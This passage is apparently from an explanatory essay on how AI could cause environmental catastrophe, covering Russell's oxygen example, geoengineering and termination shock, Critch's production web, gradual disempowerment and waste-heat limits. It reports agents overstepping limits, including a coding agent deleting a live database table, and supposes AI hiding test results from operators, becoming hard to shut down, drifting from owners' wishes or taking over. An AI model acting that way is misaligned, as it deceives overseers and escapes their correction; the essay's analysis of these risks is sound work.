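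In *Raging robots, hapless humans*, a review of Russell's book for *Nature*, Leslie (2019) found it hard to see any intelligence in examples like this one, where a capable system fails to understand that people want to breathe. His objection is reasonable, and it has become stronger since, because language models now readily interpret vague requests and can list side effects that the user never mentioned.

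But an AI that understands a wish may not act on it. A tax adviser may know exactly what parliament intended and still use a loophole. Russell argued in *If We Succeed* (2022) that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot fully specify what they want. A modern system's behaviour also depends on its training as well as the instruction it is given, and training may have rewarded something slightly different from what the developers intended, such as appearing to finish the task.

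During 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) went beyond the limits their operators intended. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recalls a smaller case from social media, in which a coding agent deleted a table from a live database, apparently as a step towards a larger goal. These cases show that systems that understand instructions well can still overstep them, but they are weaker evidence for Russell's mechanism. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against automatically blaming the objective for a failure, because the cause may lie in what the system learned or how it carried out the task.

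The AI would also need someone to manufacture the catalyst and release it, and a trial in a sealed tank of seawater would show the oxygen falling. If the catalyst could multiply by itself, a single release might be enough, but people would still have to skip or misread the trial for the disaster to happen. The AI could hide the result, but then it would be deceiving its operators, which is a worse problem than a badly worded request.

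### Machines that ask first

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to ask before acting. Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 1% chance of costing them 500. If the machine acts alone, the expected value is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9

If the AI asks first, and people always approve the good plan and reject the bad one, the expected value is 9.9. If people noticed the flaw only half the time, asking would be worth 7.4, still better than acting alone. The benefit depends on whether people can judge the plan, so they would need to know about the oxygen. The same reasoning gives the AI an incentive to let people switch it off.

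*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a stricter safeguard that blocks any action too likely to violate any plausible reading of the safety rules. It would clearly stop an AI from using up the world's oxygen, but it might also block almost any attempt to change the whole climate, because some region would probably lose rain or harvests.

People also disagree about what a repaired climate would be. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and environmental problems, contrasts conservation with aligning the turbines in a wind farm to produce the most energy. The wind farm task has a clear goal and a measurable result, while conservation has contested goals and no clear boundary around the system. Optimisation methods designed for tasks like the wind farm can fail badly at conservation. Setting the Earth's temperature has the same difficulty. A farmer in Siberia and a farmer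 in Bangladesh may want different temperatures, and making the AI more intelligent would not settle whose preference should prevail.

### Cooling the planet with particles

The most realistic way to act on the whole climate quickly is solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting some sunlight back to space. In its best-studied form, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, about 20 kilometres up, where it would form tiny reflective droplets. Volcanoes have shown that this works. Mount Pinatubo, which erupted in the Philippines in 1991, cooled the world by about half a degree the following year.

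To offset the radiative forcing from today's carbon dioxide, the Earth would have to absorb about 1% less sunlight. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites estimates that a full programme might take about 10 years to develop and cost as little as several billion dollars a year, which a single country could afford.

The particles would not remove any carbon dioxide, so the oceans would continue to acidify. An AI system scored only on temperature could meet its target while acidification, the problem in Russell's example, got worse. It could also reach the right global average temperature while one region became too hot and another too cold.

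*A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) reviewed how such a programme could contribute to a global catastrophe. Large-scale cooling would probably reduce rainfall in monsoon regions, and a poor choice of particles could damage the ozone layer. Governments acting separately might cool the planet too much. Tang and Kemp thought none of these direct effects looked capable of causing a global catastrophe, though they could not rule out an unknown tipping point. They worried more about what would happen if the cooling stopped.

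### Termination shock

Particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, so aircraft have to keep replacing them. If the flights stop while greenhouse gas levels remain high, the warming that the particles had offset returns quickly, an effect called termination shock. Baum and colleagues report simulations in which the world then warms by about 2°C per decade, more than seven times today's rate of 0.27°C.

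The danger depends on how much warming the particles were offsetting. The table assumes that two thirds of that warming returns in the first decade, a rough figure chosen for illustration.

| Warming hidden by the particles | Added in the first decade after they stop | Compared with today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5°C | 0.3°C | about the same |
| 1°C | 0.7°C | 2.5 times |
| 3°C | 2°C | 7 times |

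Stopping the flights for a short time would do little harm. Tang and Kemp cite a 2018 study by Andy Parker and Peter Irvine, which found that operators would have several months to restart them before rapid warming began. Governments would have strong reasons to do so, and the flights are cheap enough that many countries could. A severe shock would occur only if something stopped all of those countries from restarting them.

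### The double catastrophe

Baum and colleagues describe a scenario in which countries keep emitting carbon dioxide while particles spread by aircraft hold the temperature steady. Then a pandemic, nuclear war or other disaster kills much of humanity and leaves nobody able to continue the flights. The survivors run out of fuel and fertiliser and have to farm by hand, just as the climate begins to change faster than any farmer has experienced. They may not know which crops will suit the next year's weather, or have the right seeds if they do.

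If many countries shared the programme, the initial disaster would have to be enormous to stop it. Baum and colleagues note that neither world war would have been enough, because the United States and other industrial countries kept their technical capacity. A programme run by a single country would be easier to interrupt, but other countries could then take over the flights or phase them out slowly. Wide cooperation therefore makes termination less likely, but if it does happen, the world has probably already collapsed.

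They say they don't know enough to rule out human extinction, but the scenario itself includes some reasons to doubt it. The collapse would also end most emissions, which would limit how far temperatures could rise. The climate would return to roughly what it would have been without the particles, and large areas would still be habitable. Such rapid change could starve many survivors, but to kill all of them it would have to make farming, fishing and herding impossible everywhere.

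### If AI caused the collapse

AI could be a trigger, though Baum and colleagues do not name it as one. Someone might use an AI system to design a pathogen, or a misaligned system might disable power grids and airports around the world. The later warming would add to the death toll only if some people survived the first disaster.

A simple formula gives the existential risk that the cooling adds:

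added risk = chance of collapse × increase in the chance of no recovery

Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI causes a global collapse while thick cooling is in place. Suppose also that civilisation would fail to recover from 10% of such collapses without termination shock, and from 15% with it. The cooling would add 0.25 percentage points of existential risk. These inputs are invented, but the result is far above John Halstead's best guess for the existential risk from warming itself.

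Cooling might also make a collapse less likely by reducing the strain that heat and failed harvests put on governments. To avoid raising existential risk overall in this example, it would have to cut the chance of collapse by a third, from 5% to 3.3%. Research on climate and conflict suggests a far weaker link. On these assumptions, heavy reliance on particles would raise existential risk. It could still save millions of people from heat and hunger in a century without a collapse, but a calculation of existential risk doesn't include that benefit.

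### Letting AI run the cooling

No such programme exists, so the arguments for and against putting AI in charge of one are conjecture. One practical reason to do it would be speed. After a large volcanic eruption, operators would need to reduce the particles within weeks to avoid too much cooling, and perhaps increase them in the opposite hemisphere to protect rainfall. Tang and Kemp doubt that governments could agree on such changes quickly. An AI system could calculate them from satellite data in minutes.

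The same arrangement would make it harder to switch the AI off. If only the AI knew how to run the flights, shutting it down would risk termination shock, so operators might tolerate worrying behaviour for too long. This could undermine Russell's remedy, which depends on people being free to stop the machine. The buffer of several months would help only if trained people could take over within that time.

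Relying on AI could also cause otherwise separate failures to happen together. A cyberattack that crippled data centres might both cause the collapse and stop the cooling. Tang and Kemp raise a similar concern about a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, which could cut power for months or years. A cooling system that could run without AI, with its own power supply and crews in several countries, would be safer against both threats.

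The Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological progress, argues for a climate-controlled planet but accepts that controlling the Earth's temperature would create a new problem of governance. An AI operator would not remove that problem, because someone would still have to choose the temperature and decide who could change it. Whoever controlled the AI would gain power over every country's weather. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) treats deliberate changes to the climate as a matter of international security, with effects that could last for centuries. Few governments would trust a rival's software to control the climate, and a dispute over it could start a war.

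### The case for a small programme

Most of these dangers are smaller when the particles offset little warming. In the first version of *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), Tang and Kemp judged that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry "negligible risks". If it offset 0.5°C and suddenly stopped, the planet would at worst warm by about as much as it now does in 19 years. That would be harmful, especially after a collapse, but far milder than warming of 2°C in a decade.

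Tang and Kemp call this an optimistic scenario, because governments would have to manage the programme almost perfectly for decades. The programme could also stay small only if emissions fell to nearly zero. At today's emissions, carbon dioxide adds about 0.2°C of warming per decade, so holding the temperature steady for 50 years would mean masking another 1°C.

Even then, ending the artificial cooling would take time. Replacing half a degree of it would require removing about 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, as much as the world now emits in 26 years. Governments could instead phase out the particles over 50 years and accept 0.1°C of warming per decade, slow enough for farmers to adjust. Either plan would have to continue through many changes of government and probably many generations of AI systems.

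## Automated companies that use up what people need to live

An economy could ruin the environment without any person or machine intending to. The best-known scenario of this kind is the "production web", which Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

### The production web

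The story begins with technology companies selling software that can plan and use language as a management assistant. It reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff, and at some firms it replaces the chief executive. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to faster rivals, so nearly all of them automate.

The most automated companies then trade more and more with one another, supplying materials, land, buildings and power. Some have robots that can make almost anything. Together the companies produce everything they need and no longer depend on anyone else. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including work on the software itself. Within a few years, robots and software replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

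For a while people live well on cheap goods. But the companies stop using banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the records they need for audits. Antitrust cases depend on showing that consumers are worse off, which nobody can do while prices are so low. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, the factories are well defended and people cannot live without their products. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

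Oxygen is the least likely of these to run out, since even burning all known fossil fuels would barely lower its level. Farmland is more likely to run out, because machines could cover it with solar panels. A solar farm yields roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so panels on all 16 million square kilometres of the world's cropland would supply about 160 terawatts. That is eight times the world's current energy use, and if energy use grew by 10% a year, it would reach that level in about 22 years. Machines would probably put panels in the deserts first, since the Sahara alone could supply more than half as much. At that growth rate, they would use up the deserts too within a few decades, unless the heat from their energy use stopped the growth earlier.

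Critch also describes a faster version, in which automated factories build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day. At one hectare each, they would cover all the land on Earth in about two weeks. Real factories would run short of metal and power well before that, so these figures are a poor guide to how quickly people could lose their land.

### A process that nobody runs

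Critch varies the order of events, but people die out in every version. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then attract the companies with looser rules, and stricter countries have to relax theirs or fall behind.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a pattern of group behaviour that continues whoever plays each part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. In the production web, the pressure to produce more cheaply than rivals keeps the process going. If a government closes one company, another takes over its customers.

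Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped to develop the idea, advises paying more attention to a market's structure, including its monopolies, unions and regulators, than to what particular firms do. On this view, making one AI system safe would not be enough. Companies and governments would also have to reduce the competitive pressure, or agree on limits that no company could adopt alone and stay competitive.

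### Would companies destroy their own shareholders?

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), objected that the story ignores the companies' owners. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible. But its profits would belong to the shareholders, who want food and breathable air. If food ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure it as it had to build factories, and it would warn the board of what was coming. Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that the remedy is to fix them.

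Critch replied that the board would already have given up its chance to hear the warning. Regular meetings slow a company down, so the board tells the automated chief executive to stop consulting it. The AI may point out that its decisions will then drift from what the owners want, but the board accepts this because its rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they never agree to do so, partly because antitrust law discourages such agreements. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owners content while drifting from what they really want is a textbook case of misalignment.

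Pollution shows why AI that faithfully serves its owners might still fail to protect them. Suppose there are 1,000 equal companies, each owned by a different thousandth of the population. Each company can save 1 unit by dumping waste that does 10 units of harm, spread evenly over everyone. Its owners together gain 1 and bear only 0.01 of the harm, so an AI that serves only them will dump the waste. If every company does this, each group of owners gains 1 and loses 10. All of them would be better off with a binding agreement not to dump, because no group benefits from stopping alone.

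The two men also disagreed about how much it costs a company to look after people. Christiano pointed out that owners who spend part of their income fall behind only slowly. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that its owners reinvest, then

fraction of original share kept = G^(s/S − 1)

G is how many times larger the economy becomes, S is the average share of income reinvested, and s is the share that human owners reinvest. The table assumes G = 10,000 and S = 99%.

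| Human owners reinvest | They keep this much of their original share | Their wealth grows |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 100-fold |

Christiano roughly estimated a loss of about half for the first row, somewhat more than the formula gives. The calculation favours his argument because the cost of feeding people is fixed, so a growing fortune covers it more easily. But the amount of land does not grow with the economy, so its price depends on relative wealth. Owners who kept 69% of their share could still buy plenty of farmland, but those who kept 1% might not be able to, and people who owned nothing would depend on charity or taxes.

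Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China control most of the world economy, and they have regulated companies and fought wars over much less than human extinction. He thought they were few enough to reach an agreement, and that honest AI advisers would tell each leader that the alternative was death. Critch still put the chance of extinction this century through a gradual race to the bottom at 10% or more.

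For the story to end in extinction, Critch has to assume that competition stops companies from covering even the modest cost of keeping people alive, and that governments do nothing while food runs out. Christiano has to assume that AI systems tell their owners the truth, and that the law still protects owners who contribute no work. Christiano's objection is strong against extinction, because extinction would kill the shareholders too, but it is much weaker against the ruin of a region where few shareholders live.

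In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch raised his estimate to a 50% chance that people will gradually hand over control of the Earth and die out through pollution, resource depletion or war, with the last deaths most likely between 2040 and 2050. He gave a further 35% chance of extinction from a sudden loss of control.

He also gave a new reason, which is that he expects 1–10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines and to gain power by going along with it. Obedient AI would not prevent this, because it would obey those people too. He bases these percentages on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, who may be unlike the public. Even if the percentages are right, a minority that size would have to overcome everyone else. He proposes strengthening industries that serve people and not machines, such as farming and health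 care, and has co-founded a health care company for that purpose.

### Governments that no longer need people

Shulman's answer depends on governments continuing to care whether their citizens live. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments might stop caring. People influence governments and markets openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because they are needed. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who follow orders. If AI did this work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and purchases would have less influence too.

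Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and household spending about 70%. If machines earned the income, they or their owners would also decide what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but lose their say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

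Environmental law shows how this could happen. Suppose that clean air costs 1% of national output, and that dirty air would make workers 5% less productive. Clean air pays for itself if

productivity loss × labour's share of output > cost of clean air

If labour's share were 60%, dirty air would cost 3% of output, three times as much as preventing it. At 20%, the two costs would be equal. At 5%, dirty air would cost only 0.25% of output, so a finance ministry concerned with growth would have reason to oppose the rules.

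Voters would still want breathable air and would value their health for more than its effect on output, but they would need someone to enforce the law. Today an inspector breathes the same air as everyone else and can refuse an order to ignore a violation. Software that replaced inspectors might follow such an order. Strikes would achieve little against companies without workers, and police robots could break up protests. Companies could also spend part of their profits on weakening the law, as tobacco firms did for decades.

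States that rely on oil revenue offer some evidence. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they don't depend on taxing them. Oil has provided much of the Nigerian government's revenue, while spills have ruined farmland and fishing grounds in the Niger Delta. UNEP estimated in 2011 that cleaning up Ogoniland, one part of the delta, could take 25–30 years. Norway also earns a lot from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any, and it has kept strict environmental rules. Strong institutions can therefore survive oil wealth, at least while people still staff them.

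Taxing AI to pay everyone an income would help people buy food, but Kulveit and colleagues warn it would also make them dependent on the state. Chin also describes how widespread automation could leave people unable to afford to survive, and thinks most of the protection would have to come late in that process, by making sure people's needs are met.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In their account, each loss of influence leads to further losses. Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, expects people to notice what is happening, form movements and fight over it. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

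The history of pollution supports him. In 1970 about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, and within months the country had created the Environmental Protection Agency and passed a strong clean air law. But the protesters had influence because the country depended on them as workers, taxpayers and customers. Their success doesn't show whether people without that influence could do the same.

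Jedlička's point about timing is harder to answer. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, before the AI arrives. If the conflict starts that early, people will still have jobs, votes and places in the police and army, and could pass laws limiting automated companies. His argument suggests that a quiet slide is less likely, but the future could still be dangerous because the conflict might turn violent and do serious harm.

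Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people might fail to stop this decline because a country that limited AI to protect its citizens could fall behind countries that did not. The most powerful economies might then end up in the places where people had the least influence. The same competition between jurisdictions appears in Critch's story.

### Machines with different needs

In 2023, David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a related comparison with species that people have driven extinct. In ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat*, he notes that people did this by reshaping the environment, and says that AI could do the same to people if it reshaped the Earth more than they do. The comparison explains how extinction could happen without hostility, since farmers who clear a forest rarely have anything against its birds. Unlike the birds, though,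 people will design and own the AI, at least at first.

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has promoted Landry's work, claim that this head start cannot save anyone. A lay summary of Landry's argument, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, concludes that any use of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) will eventually end all carbon-based life. Landry and Ellen call the mechanism *Substrate Needs Convergence* and apply it to machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without people.

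*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* presents the argument in nine steps, without endorsing it. They come down to this:

- No system can foresee every effect of its own repairs, upgrades and copies.
- Some of the resulting changes will make parts of the machinery better at spreading.
- Those parts gradually replace the others, as in natural selection.
- No possible amount of control can stop this for ever.
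- Machines and living things need different conditions, so the machinery slowly makes the Earth unlivable for organic life.

In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen gives an example of how machines' needs differ from people's. Making chips requires temperatures of more than 1,400°C, and chips run best in extreme cold, either of which would kill a person. He reports Landry's estimate that extinction would take less than 500 years. Evolution usually works far more slowly, but machines can copy parts in days or months and reuse working code.

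The main dispute is over the fourth step. A critic replying to Ellen suggested that many copies of an AI could keep checking one another's software and shut down any that had changed. With a 256-bit checksum, a short code computed from the whole program, a random change has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of going unnoticed. Ellen answers that this works for damaged code but not for new behaviour the system learns, or for effects that arise when many machines interact. Checking may also favour the harmful changes it cannot detect.

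He is right that a checksum cannot show whether a new factory is safe, but it does not follow that control must fail. Airlines and nuclear plants have many interacting parts, and their operators keep most errors from building up. Landry and Ellen need a proof that no amount of checking, spare capacity or caution would be enough, and neither *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* nor Ellen's essay contains one.

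The last step also has a gap, because conditions that would kill people can be contained. A furnace at 1,400°C can stand in a town without harming anyone because the heat stays inside. For machines to make the planet lethal, their conditions would have to spread outdoors. That could happen if containment cost money and machines operating without it outgrew the rest, but laws can change those costs.

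The critic also proposed that an AI that cared about people could move its industry to other planets, rebuild itself from materials closer to living tissue, or shut itself down once it understood the danger. Ellen replies that this assumes the AI will still care about people by then, which he denies. But an AI that began with good aims might see the problem within years, long before centuries of drift changed those aims.

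### Lessons from ordinary pollution

Factory owners have always had a reason to let others bear the harm their factories cause. The three arguments differ on why people would fail to stop that harm this time.

| Case | Why the damage would continue | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pollution | Polluters save money while others bear the harm | Laws, lawsuits, strikes and boycotts |
| Production web | Competition punishes restraint, and regulators cannot keep up | Agreements that limit competition |
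| Gradual disempowerment | Governments lose their reasons to protect people | Limits set while people still have influence |
| Landry and Ellen | Machinery that spreads fastest replaces the rest | Never building self-sustaining machinery |

Governments have often succeeded in reducing ordinary pollution. American emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020, while the economy grew almost fourfold. This is evidence that competition doesn't always defeat regulation. Carbon dioxide has been harder to control, because the harm comes late and falls largely on other countries, and cutting emissions means replacing most of the world's energy supply. Damage from automated companies could resemble either case. Poisoned drinking water would alarm people at once, but the slow purchase of farmland by companies that also supplied cheap food might not.

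*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* gives a reason to expect machines to do more environmental harm than people. People who ruin their surroundings eventually suffer for it, which gives them a reason to stop, but machines that need neither food nor clean air would have no such reason of their own. This difference matters less while people own the machines, and becomes decisive only if people lose control of them.

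The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers a partial answer to the race between countries. It ended about 99% of the production and use of the gases it covers, partly because its members restricted trade in those gases with countries that stayed outside. A similar rule could shut automated companies out of large markets if they moved to a country with weak environmental laws. It would work only while those companies still needed customers elsewhere, and in Critch's story they stop needing those customers well before the farmland runs out.

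## Heat from an industry run by machines

Automated companies could overheat the planet without burning any fossil fuel, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. This waste heat has little effect on the global climate today, but it could become dangerous if machines built factories and power stations much faster than people can.

The best-known version of this danger comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. The book tells the story of Sable, a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In The Spectator's retelling of the ending, solar cells darken the sky and crops fail. Tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil.

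The story is an illustration, not a forecast. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Hiscott, 2025) says Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can predict how a superintelligence would win, only that it would. But anyone can check whether the heat in the story is plausible.

### How much waste heat would be dangerous?

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that is 0.04 watts per square metre (W/m²). *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the same figure and compares it with the 2.7 W/m² that greenhouse gases add, which is nearly 70 times as much.

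A hundredfold rise in energy use would release about 3.9 W/m² of waste heat, slightly more than the 3.7 W/m² of heating from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. At the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, this would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. The machines would stop releasing heat as soon as they were switched off, whereas carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat long after it is emitted.

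*Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) gives a runaway limit of 282 W/m², so the Earth could take another 42 W/m² before reaching it. That margin equals about 21,000 TW, or 1,070 times present energy use. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) lists older calculations of the limit, 290 and 310 W/m², which would raise the multiple to about 1,300 and 1,800.

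The danger could also start sooner, because a steamy atmosphere absorbs more sunlight. In the 2013 model, it absorbs 294 W/m² of sunlight, which is more than it can radiate to space. Once most of the oceans had evaporated, the planet might stay hot even if every machine stopped.

People would die well before that. About 380 times present energy use would be enough to cause 11–12°C of warming, at which lethal heat would reach the places where most people live today. The table shows how soon each level would arrive at different growth rates.

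| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat | Eventual effect | Growing 3% a year | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.4 W/m² | 0.3°C of warming | 78 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 100 times | 3.9 W/m² | 3°C | 156 years | 13 years | 7 years |
| 380 times | 15 W/m² | 12°C | 201 years | 17 years | 9 years |
| 1,070 times | 42 W/m² | Runaway greenhouse | 236 years | 20 years | 10 years |

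These temperatures are based on warming staying proportional to the added heat, an assumption that becomes less reliable towards the bottom of the table. The oceans would delay the warming only slightly. At 42 W/m², the extra heat could at first warm the top 70 metres of the sea by about 6°C a year.

Balbi and Lingam's own formula gives much less warming, 12°C for 42 W/m², because it holds the greenhouse effect constant. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates the warming, since a hotter atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

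### How long the oceans would take to boil

Reaching the runaway limit would start the oceans evaporating, but finishing the job takes an enormous amount of energy. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, give the volume of seawater as 1,386 million cubic kilometres, which weighs about 1.4 × 10²¹ kg. Heating and evaporating each kilogram takes about 2.6 million joules, so the total is about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. Only heat above the runaway limit counts towards it:

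time to boil the oceans = 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules ÷ heat in excess of the limit

If the machines released twice the heat needed to reach the limit, the excess would be 21,000 TW, and the oceans would take about 5,500 years to boil away. To boil them away in a century, the machines would have to use energy about 60,000 times as fast as people do today.

The word "boil" is also imprecise. Goldblatt and Watson explain that the evaporated water would add to the air pressure, which raises the boiling point. Some ocean would stay liquid until the surface reached about 374°C.

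Seawater contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that can fuel fusion. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate its energy at 15.8 trillion exajoules, about 4,000 times what it would take to boil the oceans. If energy use doubled every year, the total heat released would be enough to boil the oceans after about 22 years. By then the machines would give off 160,000 W/m², more than a hundred times the strength of direct sunlight in space, and they would have to keep working in that heat.

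Generators that copied themselves every hour, starting from a single one-watt generator, would reach the runaway limit in 54 hours if they never ran short of materials. Some bacteria copy themselves about once an hour, but nobody knows how to build a fusion generator that could. Energy supply therefore doesn't rule out the book's ending, but the ending depends on a purely conjectural machine.

### Papers that predict a date

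Some recent papers estimate when the oceans would boil, but they leave out the most important physics. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, calculates that the oceans would boil about 26 years after the invention of superintelligence if the economy then grew by 35% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate 67 years with energy growth of 15% a year.

Both calculations assume that the planet can always shed more heat by getting hotter, and that the oceans boil when the surface averages 100°C. Naudé's calculation requires about ten times the waste heat needed to reach the runaway limit. Nachtrieb and Smith's requires twenty times as much, because their formula also starts from a planet with no greenhouse effect. With the 282 W/m² limit, a runaway would start in about 22 years at Naudé's growth rate and 47 years at Nachtrieb and Smith's, but the oceans would take longer to evaporate.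 Naudé also says energy would grow by 31.5% a year but mistakenly divides by 35%. Using the correct rate raises his estimate from 26 years to 30.

The growth rates are harder to defend than the physics. Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15% annual rate from the recent growth of AI's electricity demand, but apply it to all the energy people use. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 0.055 TW, or about 1/360 of the world's energy use. From that level, 15% annual growth would take 86 years to reach the runaway limit, even if costs, shortages or laws never slowed it.

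Such extrapolations are more useful for showing that growth on Earth must stop. The physics blog Do the Math calculates that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would match the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years. Nobody could live on a planet that released so much heat, so the growth would have to end or move off the planet.

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) plot heat from machines rising towards a planetary limit, but don't give a value for that limit. They claim that the Earth is already close to the most heat it can shed, but it could shed about a thousand times today's waste heat on top of what it sheds now. They also suggest that AI could cool the planet by making society more efficient, but eliminating all human waste heat would cool it by only about 0.03°C.

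### How quickly machines could build machines

The argument for much faster growth is that factories could make their own workers. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss it in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They call the process an industrial explosion and expect it to have three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Researchers at the group roughly estimate that this could raise output tenfold, because each worker would be more productive, firms would be better run and office workers would move into manual jobs. In the second stage, robots do all the work, including building more robots. The third stage is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines build products up from molecules.

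The growth rate in the second stage depends on how long factories take to produce equipment worth as much as they are. American manufacturing adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machinery, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to one year. Small living things multiply much faster, with rat populations doubling in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, so the group's researchers think machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

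Learning could speed up growth. If the doubling time started at a year and halved after every three doublings, a hundredfold rise would take less than five years, and the runaway limit would come about nine months later. That rate of learning comes from the whole economy, so it may not apply to robots.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses more detailed data. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, started from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, assumed that machines did all the work, and calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce itself. Its output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years when construction delays were included. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changed the result, because they are a small share of what the economy produces.

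A real economy would start more slowly, because it has few robots and would need many. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If all energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, a hundredfold rise would take nearly 11 years instead of 7. Binder expects doubling times closer to two years if the economy uses only solar and nuclear power.

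Present growth is also uneven. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. The much older industrial robot arm business made 570,000 units, with production doubling only every eight years. In the most comparable past cases, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, a surge in demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. Single products can grow as fast as Binder describes, at least from a small base, but the physical output of today's whole economy takes decades to double. He argues that the supply of workers is what holds it back.

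Binder also considers whether shortages of natural resources or workers would limit growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so scarcer minerals would barely slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. All of this assumes that AI can do any job a person can. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

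### Which energy source the machines use

Fossil fuels could not keep waste heat at a dangerous level for long. Given the resources that Nachtrieb and Smith list, all the coal, oil and gas in the ground would sustain a hundredfold rise in energy use for about ten years, and energy use at the runaway limit for less than one. In that time, the carbon dioxide would do far more harm than the waste heat. Supplying a hundred times today's energy from coal alone would release about 6,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in one year, as much as people now emit in 140 years.

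Solar power on Earth adds less heat than fusion, because the sunlight would have arrived anyway. The extra heat comes from panels that reflect less of it than the ground did. Balbi and Lingam calculate

extra heat = power × (A − Aₛ) ÷ (1 − Aₛ)

where A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and Aₛ is the share that the panels reflect. Perfectly black panels would thus add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power.

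The formula assumes that panels turn all the sunlight they absorb into power, which no panel can do. A panel that reflects 10% of sunlight and turns 25% into electricity would add one watt of heat for each watt of electricity in a desert that reflects 35%, and 0.2 watts on darker ground that reflects 15%. A fusion station that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity.

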